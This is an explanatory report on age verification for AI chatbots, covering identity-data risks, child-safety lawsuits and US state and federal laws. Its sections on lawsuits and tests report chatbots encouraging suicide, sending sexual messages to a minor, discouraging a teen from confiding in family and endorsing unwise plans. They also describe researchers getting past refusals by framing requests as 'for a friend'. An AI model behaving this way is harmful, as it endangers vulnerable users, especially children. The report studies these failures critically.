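# Age verification for AI chatbots and the security of the identity data it collects

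## What is an age check, and who handles the data?

An age check is how an online service finds out whether a user is old enough for what it offers. Gambling and pornography sites were among the first services legally required to have one. Governments increasingly ask the same of AI chatbots, which are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, and especially of companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Specialists call all such methods age assurance. The operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public and has the legal duty to check ages.

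Suppose that a 34-year-old in the United States uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. She gave her date of birth when she opened the account, but OpenAI also uses software to predict whether she is under 18. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software uses information such as the general topics she talks about, the times of day she uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. One day the software wrongly predicts that she is under 18, and her account moves to a version for teenagers, which limits graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play, among other things. OpenAI emails her that she can verify her age to get the adult version back.

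If she does, she deals with a second company, Persona, a verification vendor that carries out the check for the operator. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It reads the date of birth from an ID and compares the selfie with the ID photograph. Her name, birth date and photograph must be legible, but she may cover the ID number. OpenAI says that it receives only her date of birth or an age prediction, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days.

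Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists what the company may collect during an age check besides the photographs that the user notices. Depending on the method, this can include the user's IP address and the rough location it reveals, their device and browser, how long they took, whether they pasted text into a field, and in some cases account details from their mobile carrier.

Persona in turn relies on other companies for much of its infrastructure. It may process face data on cloud services from Amazon, Google and the database company MongoDB. It also lists 17 outside companies that may handle its clients' data, ten of which it marks as required for its services. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both listed for data extraction, which only some services involve, so the list does not contradict OpenAI's statement about its own users' IDs. It does give an idea of how many companies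 can be involved in handling a single upload.

Another party is the document's issuer, here a state motor-vehicle agency. It recorded her birth date years earlier and does not need to be told about the check. However, Persona may compare her details with government ID registries, credit bureaus, utility companies and mobile networks, depending on what is available in the country.

The last party is customer support, which gets involved only when a check goes wrong. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, a user who fails too many times gets a message to contact support. A person may then have to review evidence that a program could not read. Some operators give this work to a contractor, as the chat platform Discord did. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), intruders may have accessed the ID photographs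 of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals. Cyber Daily reported that the contractor, 5CA, says its systems remain secure.

Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical review from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reduce age checking to two roles. An evaluator decides whether the user is in the right age range, and an enforcer allows or blocks access. In the ChatGPT case, Persona evaluates and OpenAI enforces. This split protects the user somewhat, because Persona learns who she is and which service she wants to use but not what she says there, while OpenAI knows what she says but never sees her licence. However, Rescorla and colleagues point out that nothing technical stops two such companies from matching their records, and the user has no way to make sure that they don't.

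### Four ways to establish an age

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user ticks a box or types a date of birth and nobody checks it. It collects very little data, but users who are willing to lie can almost always get past it. AVPA, the trade association for age-checking companies, does not count it as age assurance in its *Definitions*. Self-declaration is still common. OECD research cited by BSI, the British standards body, found that only two of 50 online services aimed at children systematically assure age when a user opens an account.

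Age verification checks a user's age against a reliable record. Either the user submits a copy of a document such as a passport or driver's licence, usually with a selfie to show that the document is theirs, or a bank or other institution that already has the user's birth date confirms their age.

Age estimation calculates a probable age from a bodily feature, almost always the face. It collects a selfie or a short video, and who receives that scan depends on where the calculation runs. Discord says its face estimation runs entirely on the user's device, so the scan stays there and the company receives only an age group.

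Age inference deduces a user's probable age from behaviour or account data that the operator already holds, so the user doesn't have to provide anything new. This data includes the topics users discuss, the hours they are active and their habits. ChatGPT also uses the age the user stated, according to OpenAI. Because the method needs a history, it cannot judge the age of a new user on first contact. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, a German review of the field, that it gives companies a reason to gather and keep more data about everyone.

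The term "inference" has no settled meaning in the field. Most writers use it for behavioural data, but Rescorla and colleagues call that "behavioral signals" and reserve "inference" for records tied to a person's identity. In this report, inference means working out a user's age from behaviour and account data.

Operators rarely rely on one method. It is hard to judge from a face whether someone near the age limit is over it, many people have no suitable document, and behavioural data takes time to accumulate, so Rescorla and colleagues conclude that any workable system has to offer several methods. The ChatGPT user may well encounter three of the four methods. She declares a birth date, software infers that it might be false, and Persona then either estimates her age from a selfie or verifies it from her licence.

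### Two kinds of error, and why adults take part

An age check can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means passing a minor as an adult, and false rejection means refusing an adult as a minor, as happened to the woman in the example. When an operator makes a given method stricter, it catches more minors but also wrongly refuses more adults.

The share of flagged users who are adults depends heavily on how many minors use the service. A hypothetical service has 1,000 users, 20 of them under 18. Its software catches 18 of the minors but wrongly flags one in twenty adults, or 49 people. The operator therefore asks 67 people for proof of age, nearly three in four of whom are adults, and misses two minors. If correcting a wrong guess requires a selfie or an ID, each wrongly flagged adult must choose between a reduced service and handing over personal data.

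An operator cannot check only the children, because it does not know in advance who they are. A minor who wants the adult version makes the same claim as an adult, so the claim "I am over 18" is the one that needs evidence, and adults make it far more often. Age inference spares most adults the upload, but it still checks them, because it examines everybody's account. OpenAI lets users who object to the prediction avoid it by verifying with Persona, where that option is available, so an adult can choose between two kinds of scrutiny. According to Rescorla and colleagues, no technically feasible system would keep out all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults.

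Some adults fail an age check because they have no photo ID. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of adults in the United States have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. Among people aged 15 to 19, the share is 60%. A system that accepts only documents rejects these people whatever their age.

### Proving age and proving identity

The question "Is this user over 18?" has two possible answers, so the answer contains one bit of information. A date of birth contains about fifteen bits, because it picks out one day from some 30,000 in an eighty-year span. A driver's licence adds a name, a home address, a document number and a photograph. Anyone who collects the licence just to check that a user is over 18 also collects all this other information, which is the part useful to a thief.

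The gap is not inherent in checking age. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for age assurance systems, treats age as one attribute of identity and notes that establishing it does not necessarily require the full identity. In Rescorla and colleagues' scheme, the evaluator usually needs to pass on only a yes or a no. But a service with separate versions for teenagers and adults has to know when a teenager turns 18, so somebody must either store an approximate age or repeat the check. OpenAI uses the verified birth date to move accounts out of the teenage version.

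Many age checks ask for a lot of data, partly because a document on its own shows only that somebody is old enough. To connect the document to the person at the keyboard, the vendor compares that person's face with the photo on it, which makes the age check hard to tell from an identity check. Laws have also encouraged this. Of the 25 US states that had age-verification laws for pornography in January 2026, 16 name a government ID as a way to comply, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026).

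Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check meant to establish who a user of its chatbot is, in order to prevent abuse and enforce the company's rules. Persona runs the check, which requires a physical government ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems but can open the records at Persona, for instance to review an appeal. A user who had just proved her age to ChatGPT with a licence would notice little difference, although OpenAI needed to confirm only her age.

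### What sets chatbots apart

Most experience with age checks comes from pornography sites and, more recently, social networks. Chatbots resemble neither very closely.

A pornography site is for adults, so its age check only has to decide whether to admit a visitor, who often has no account and doesn't want one. A general chatbot may help a fifteen-year-old with algebra and also discuss sex or loneliness with an adult. Rescorla and colleagues therefore place chatbots mainly among the services that use age to set safer defaults, whereas pornography and gambling sites more typically block minors outright. ChatGPT sets safer defaults in this way, but Claude's users must all be at least 18, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. In some US states, Anthropic enforces this with age information from the app store.

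The difference affects how serious a mistake is for the user. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can still use it with some topics restricted, whereas an adult mistaken for a minor by a service that blocks minors loses access. The ChatGPT user can therefore decide that uploading proof of age is not worth it. Minors also have less reason to cheat if the teenage version is good enough.

Social networks and chatbots both have accounts and plenty of behavioural data, but much of what people post on social networks is meant for others to read. A chatbot conversation has no other human in it, users often say things they would not post, and operators often store the text. This makes chatbots well suited to age inference, as Lueks and colleagues observe of platforms built on language models. It also makes any link between an account and a legal name riskier, since the account may hold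 months of conversations about health, work or marriage.

It is also hard to tell which chatbots the rules cover. Many laws define a companion by what the system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it, so a general assistant that remembers its user and talks warmly may count as one. The two also overlap in use. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warns on its page about Claude, a general assistant, that some AI chatbots can serve as companions, with particular risks for children.

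### The two risks

One risk is that children come to harm because an operator does not know they are children and so canngive them the protections meant for their age. 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights organisation, has argued this since 2021, when it called for a statutory code of practice and set out 11 standards for recognising children online.

The other is harm to everyone whose data the check collects, through theft, misuse or tracking. This group includes children, especially where the age limit is below 18 and minors themselves must supply proof of age.

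People who study age checks disagree about how much they must put users' data at risk. More than 400 academics signed a joint statement critical of age assurance in early 2026. AVPA (2026) replied that they had judged the whole idea by its worst designs, which are centralised and rely heavily on identity documents. The reply has some force, since a face scan that stays on a phone carries a very different risk from a stored passport image. Still, Rescorla and colleagues found that the most common systems require users to identify themselves or send an image of their face, and that the more private designs are not yet widely used. A user's data is at risk from the moment she uploads it, whether or not the check works, while a child benefits only if the check identifies that child as underage and the restricted version is in fact safer.

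## What harms to children are the checks meant to prevent?

The case for age checks on chatbots rests mostly on lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, and on tests in which researchers posing as minors received dangerous replies. Surveys suggest many children could be exposed. There is much less evidence about how chatbots affect the average young user.

### The lawsuits

Character.AI lets people chat with "characters", most of which other users have created. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, that October. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* encouraged him shortly before his death. Her complaint also included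 quotes from sexual exchanges between the chatbot and her son.

The complaint reproduces many of the messages, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish that the messages caused Setzer's death. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and similar suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers did not disclose. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, so no jury weighed the evidence on cause.

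Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations.

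OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both accounts could be largely true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give harmful answers at other times. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

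The Raine case is still pending. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). More suits have followed, including one by the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

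The eight state cases concern consumer protection more than any single death. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users are children. This accusation is awkward for operators, because identifying children often means collecting more data about everybody.

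The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI says it has already built protections for young users and will keep improving them. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing may help OpenAI's defence, but the states say it is far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous. The suits are less than two months old, and the allegations remain unproven.

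### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social purposes, such as friendship, emotional support, romantic role-play or conversation practice.

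The 72% figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, and the survey defined companions broadly enough to include general assistants used that way. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025 and asked about particular products. In *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, it reported that 64% used chatbots of any kind and about three in ten did so daily, while 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the chatbots that teenagers use.

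Some young people turn to chatbots when they are in distress. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open*, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. The share was higher among those aged 18 and over.

OpenAI's own figures are more reassuring. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users average under 15 minutes a day on it. But a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it, and the average can be low even if a small group uses it very heavily. In AsiaOne's report, Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are teenagers or children. If it does not, its averages leave out the minors who pass as adults.

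### What researchers found when they posed as minors

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but they often got an answer by saying that the information was for a friend or a presentation. The group then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through the interface that software developers use, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Teenagers normally use the app instead, where the rate may have been different.

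Two other campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025 with accounts registered to children. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation. The researchers used long role-plays and decided what counted as harmful, so the count does not measure how likely a child is to be harmed.

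The psychiatrist Andrew Clark ran a smaller but more controlled test, published in *JMIR Mental Health* in 2025. He presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with fictional teenagers who each proposed something unwise. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases (32%). Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, and three supported a 14-year-old boy's plan to date his 24-year-old teacher. All ten opposed a teenager's wish to try cocaine. The results suggest that the chatbots handled a familiar danger better than one that required understanding the teenager's situation.

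All three tests used prompts meant to expose failures, so they show what a chatbot can be led to say, not how often children hear it. They also predate many current safeguards, but newer products have failed tests too. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne, Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT's teenage version were failing. It called on OpenAI to admit only adults until the company had a safe version for teenagers.

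### Effects on young users

Loneliness or anxiety may lead teenagers to use chatbots more, so a correlation between heavy use and poor mental health does not show that chatbots cause it. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) found signs of this pattern in *I Am Here for You*, an experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15. They showed participants a chatbot that talked like a friend and another that was open about being a machine. Most of the young people preferred the friendly one, and this group reported more stress and anxiety, and weaker relationships with family and peers, than the rest. The children most drawn to companion chatbots may therefore be the ones a bad chatbot could harm most, even if chatbots did not cause their difficulties.

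Randomised trials can separate cause from correlation, but the best-known ones recruited adults. Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this central finding is a correlation.

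There is also evidence that chatbots can help people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI companion eased adults' loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 93% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice called the advice helpful. That is weak evidence that the advice was good, since people in distress may also like being agreed with. ITIF, a technology policy institute that opposes mandatory age checks, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that chatbots can help young people who have nobody to talk to or cannot find a therapist. If so, a ban on minors would take this help away from some of the children it is meant to protect. ITIF still accepts that the deaths show a clear need for regulation, and it wants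 more research on children.

### What companies did before the law required it

Character.AI made the largest change. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited their chat time to two hours a day, then removed the feature in late November, leaving them with more structured activities such as interactive stories. No statute yet required this. To enforce the rule, the company introduced age inference backed by outside checks, including Persona's.

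Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Smirks and Pangs has won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that users' accounts and chat histories will pass to the buyer, but that no accounts or data of users under 18 will. A court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI can hold back only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the chats of a 15-year-old who passed as an adult would presumably be transferred too.

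OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and introduced age prediction later. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed those passages. It has since barred teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. Companies can act without a mandate, but most of these measures followed a lawsuit or bad publicity.

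### Which of these harms depend on age?

Knowing a user's age helps most where a reply is acceptable for an adult but wrong for a child. Sexual role-play is the clearest example, and an operator cannot withhold it from minors alone without some idea of which users are minors. Operators also need this information to ask for a parent's consent before using a child's data. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state's new law bars companion chatbots from encouraging secrecy in users under 18 or claiming to be a real person with emotions. Such behaviour can mislead adults too, but young children are less able to tell the real from the imaginary.

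Encouragement of suicide is dangerous at any age. In five of the suits against OpenAI, the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On the morning of his death, the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, wrote that it was time to end his life, and ChatGPT told him to "rest easy", according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A perfect age check would have confirmed that he was an adult and left him with the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Delusions and bad medical advice also harm adults, which is a reason to apply some protections to every user.

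In a crisis, an operator that knows a user is 15 can alert a parent or end the conversation sooner than it would with an adult. But Setzer and Raine both met the minimum age of 13 for the services they used, although OpenAI required a parent's permission for users under 18. An age check could have protected them only by moving them to a safer version, and when they died neither company had a separate version for teenagers.

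## What do US laws and bills require of chatbots?

No federal law yet requires a chatbot operator to find out whether a user is a child, so states have written their own rules. Twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California, Colorado, Georgia and New York all have rules meant to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or showing sexual content to minors. They differ on how much an operator must do to identify minors, which largely determines how many adults have to prove their age.

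### Duties toward users known to be minors

California's SB 243 requires the least. The governor approved it in October 2025 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general assistants.

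SB 243 requires every operator it covers to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law does not require operators to check anyone's age. This spares adults from handing over data, but it also gives operators a reason not to check, since the extra duties apply only when they know a user is a minor. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

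Under *Senate Bill 540*, as the Georgia General Assembly passed it in 2026, most duties toward minors apply if the operator knew or "reasonably should have known" that the user was a minor. An operator therefore can't always avoid these duties by not knowing a user's age. The bill requires an age check only before a user opens a feature that may generate sexually explicit content.

Georgia's bill also defines companion chatbots narrowly. A system counts only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Fines could still grow quickly, because each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected. A knowing violation that affects 100 users for ten days could bring fines of up to $10 million.

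The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises Colorado's HB26-1263, which the governor signed on 29 May 2026. From January 2027, operators of publicly available conversational AI must use "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods to estimate every user's age. Most of the act's duties apply only once an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator then may not offer rewards for using the chatbot more, and it must take technically feasible measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence.

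The word "estimate" leaves open whether an operator should scan faces, study account data or do something else. The attorney general proposed rules in August to settle this. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rules would reject self-declaration on its own, forbid operators to make government ID the only method and require them to reassess a user's age when new signals point to a different one. The rules also explain when an operator has "willfully disregarded" clear and convincing information that a user is a minor, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

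These rules may still change. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a comment deadline of 26 October 2026, unless the hearing ran longer. That left operators about two months between the deadline and the start of the act.

### California's choice between checking ages and protecting everyone

California replaced much of SB 243 within a year with SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Operators of companion chatbots can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children, according to the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

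An operator that chooses to determine ages will mostly rely on an age signal, an age range that a device or app store passes to the app. A chatbot that people open in a web browser may receive no signal. Its operator must then have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the draft regulations under that law accept facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but reject self-declaration. An adult who uses the app may therefore not need to do anything more, while one who uses only a browser could be asked for a face scan or a licence.

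An operator that applies the protections to every user needs no age data, but its adult users then face significant restrictions. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next by default or send push notifications. It must limit each session to one hour and daily use to two hours. These settings stay in place unless the operator has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions or flattering the user excessively.

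A simple homework helper could operate under these limits, but a romantic companion app for adults could not, and people who use a general assistant at work would soon reach the two-hour limit. Most large operators will probably choose to determine users' ages instead. Accepting the limits still gives operators one lawful way to serve the public without collecting proof of age.

Operators can also exclude children altogether. They must then check ages and publish how they do it, but they are exempt from nearly all the other duties, including risk assessments and independent audits. Banning minors is therefore cheaper for a company that earns little from them.

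SB 1119 bars operators from selling children's personal information but sets no deadline of its own for deleting age-check data. If an operator has warned a parent about an imminent risk of suicide, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must preserve the relevant chats for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. Families and courts may need this evidence, which was central to the Setzer and Raine cases. But these chats are also among the most sensitive an operator holds, and an intruder could get access to them while they are stored.

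Read literally, the statute also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors, but most of the replacements start only on 1 July. The suicide protocol for all users stays in force during the gap.

The bill's supporters stress that it checks ages with little identity data. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, describes the age signal as privacy protective. Industry groups had other objections. TechNet worried about overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text partly addresses both complaints. It removes the overlapping duties toward minors and exempts companies with revenue under $500 million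 from audits until 2032.

### New York's rule for users who have not shown they are adults

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" chatbot features that an operator may provide only to users it has determined, by an approved method, not to be minors. Adults who refuse the check can still use the chatbot without those features. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

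The list includes plainly dangerous behavior, such as promoting suicide or disordered eating, but also things most chatbots do in ordinary conversation. Without an age check, a chatbot is barred from offering anything framed as its personal opinion, flattering the user, or using personal matters the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier. The statute covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts customer-service and research tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so ChatGPT and Claude would not qualify.

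The list applies only until the user passes the check, so S9051B does not stop a chatbot from encouraging a verified adult, such as the 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, to die by suicide. However, it leaves an earlier New York law on AI companions in force.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that the bill contradicts itself. The bill defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor, which suggests that an operator need not find out whether users are minors. Yet it also requires the operator to check users before providing the barred features. The council wrote about an earlier version, but both clauses remain in the final text.

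The two clauses can work together, however. An operator must satisfy both conditions, so not knowing that a user is a minor is never enough on its own to let it offer a barred feature. If it runs an approved check and a 16-year-old passes as an adult, it still lacks actual knowledge that the user is a minor. On this reading, the definition protects an operator from liability for an honest mistake, while the duty to check remains nearly universal. This doesn't resolve the council's practical concern that operators will withdraw or restrict some tools, which would most hurt poorer students who use them in place of private tutors.

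New York focuses more on the data than the other states do. Unless separate regulations apply, an operator must offer at least two methods of checking age, and one of them must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement of age counts only if they say they are a minor. The operator must delete the information immediately after each attempt and may not use it for anything else.

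The deletion rule has an exception for data that another state or federal law requires the operator to keep. It is unclear how much data operators will think they need to keep to prove that they ran the checks. A record of the date, method and result would normally be enough, without a copy of a licence. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

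Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, called it the strongest law in the country for protecting children from predatory AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the barred behaviours are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". An operator can easily recognise a chatbot's claim to be human, but will find it much harder to tell when a friendly reply becomes flattery.

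### How the laws compare

The table compares the state laws with the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress. Colorado's penalty figure comes from *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026) by Healthier Colorado, a group that supported the law.

| Law or bill | Systems covered | Accepted methods | Deletion and security | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | No check | No rule for age checks | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
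| California SB 1119 | Same as SB 243 | Age signal, or a reasonable determination where no signal is available; no check if all users get the protections | No deletion deadline of its own; no sale of children's data | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; private suits for actual harm | 1 January 2027; most protections 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Most conversational generative AI | At least two methods, one of them without government ID or anonymous to the operator | Immediate deletion, with an exception for other laws; no other use | Up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
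| Colorado HB26-1263 | Public conversational AI | Commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods | General duty to protect minors' data | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 540, as passed | Companions that meet a three-part test | Commercially reasonable method, only before sexually explicit features | 24 hours, or longer where law permits; no sale or other use | Up to $10,000 per knowing violation, for each user and day | 1 July 2027 |
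| GUARD Act, committee text | Checks for AI companions; disclosures for all chatbots | Verified ID, age data derived from it, or another commercially reasonable method | Minimal collection, encrypted transmission, limited retention, no transfers | Up to $250,000 per violation | 180 days after enactment |

The deletion rules have gaps. Georgia limits retention to "24 hours or another specified time if permitted by law, whichever is longer", so a company could arguably keep the data for 30 days if another law permits it. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), Colorado's act has only a general duty to protect a minor's privacy and data. Most people who prove their age will be adults, whose data that duty does not cover.

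### Which version of the GUARD Act did the committee adopt?

The GUARD Act goes further than the state laws because it would ban minors from using AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the vote (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

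Press accounts differ on which chatbots the bill would cover. Medill (2026), Northwestern University's news service, reported that all chatbots would have to verify a user's age. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would verify their ages before using an AI companion.

The Record is right on this point. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) is the version the committee sent to the full Senate on 11 May. It shows the original bill struck through, followed by the replacement text. The original required accounts and age checks for every "artificial intelligence chatbot", but the replacement requires them only for an "AI companion". The replacement matches Hawley's amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue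 Act of 2026* (2026), apart from small changes in wording.

The confusion may come from a House bill with the same name, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), which two representatives introduced on the day of the committee vote. The House bill keeps the wider wording and the original maximum penalty of $100,000, the figure that The Record gave. The committee's text raises the maximum to $250,000.

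The narrower wording may still cover general assistants. The committee's text defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further conditions. Either it shows persistent affection or engages with a user's "emotional disclosures", or it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The original text covered only chatbots designed to encourage such interaction. The new definition depends on behaviour instead, so a general assistant that responds warmly when someone describes a divorce could meet it, even if its maker did not design it to encourage emotional interaction.

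Two new criminal offences also apply to every chatbot. One covers sexual content for minors, and the other covers soliciting or coercing minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. Both apply to operators that act with "reckless disregard", so the operator of a general assistant might check ages just to show that it was not reckless. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted in The Record that companies facing this kind of uncertainty would restrict features or block minors entirely. If so, Medill's description may fit what companies do better than it fits the text.

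### The GUARD Act clause by clause

The bill requires everyone who uses an AI companion to have an account. On the day the law takes effect, operators must freeze every existing companion account until its user proves they are an adult. New users must prove this when they sign up. The bill does not mention the accounts of people who never prove their age. Their conversations could stay on the operator's servers, where the users cannot reach them, unless another law or the operator's own policy leads to deletion.

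Under the bill, users can prove their age with a verified form of identification, or with age information from a bank, operating system or app store if that information comes from such identification. The bill also accepts "any other commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether a user is an adult. This provision would probably allow face estimation, and it matters to adults who have no photo ID. Typing a birth date is not enough. The original bill would have required each user to go through every method the operator used, multiplying the data collected, but the committee dropped that clause.

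Operators may hire verification vendors but remain liable for compliance. They may not hire a vendor based in, or closely affiliated with, a "covered nation", which federal law defines as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

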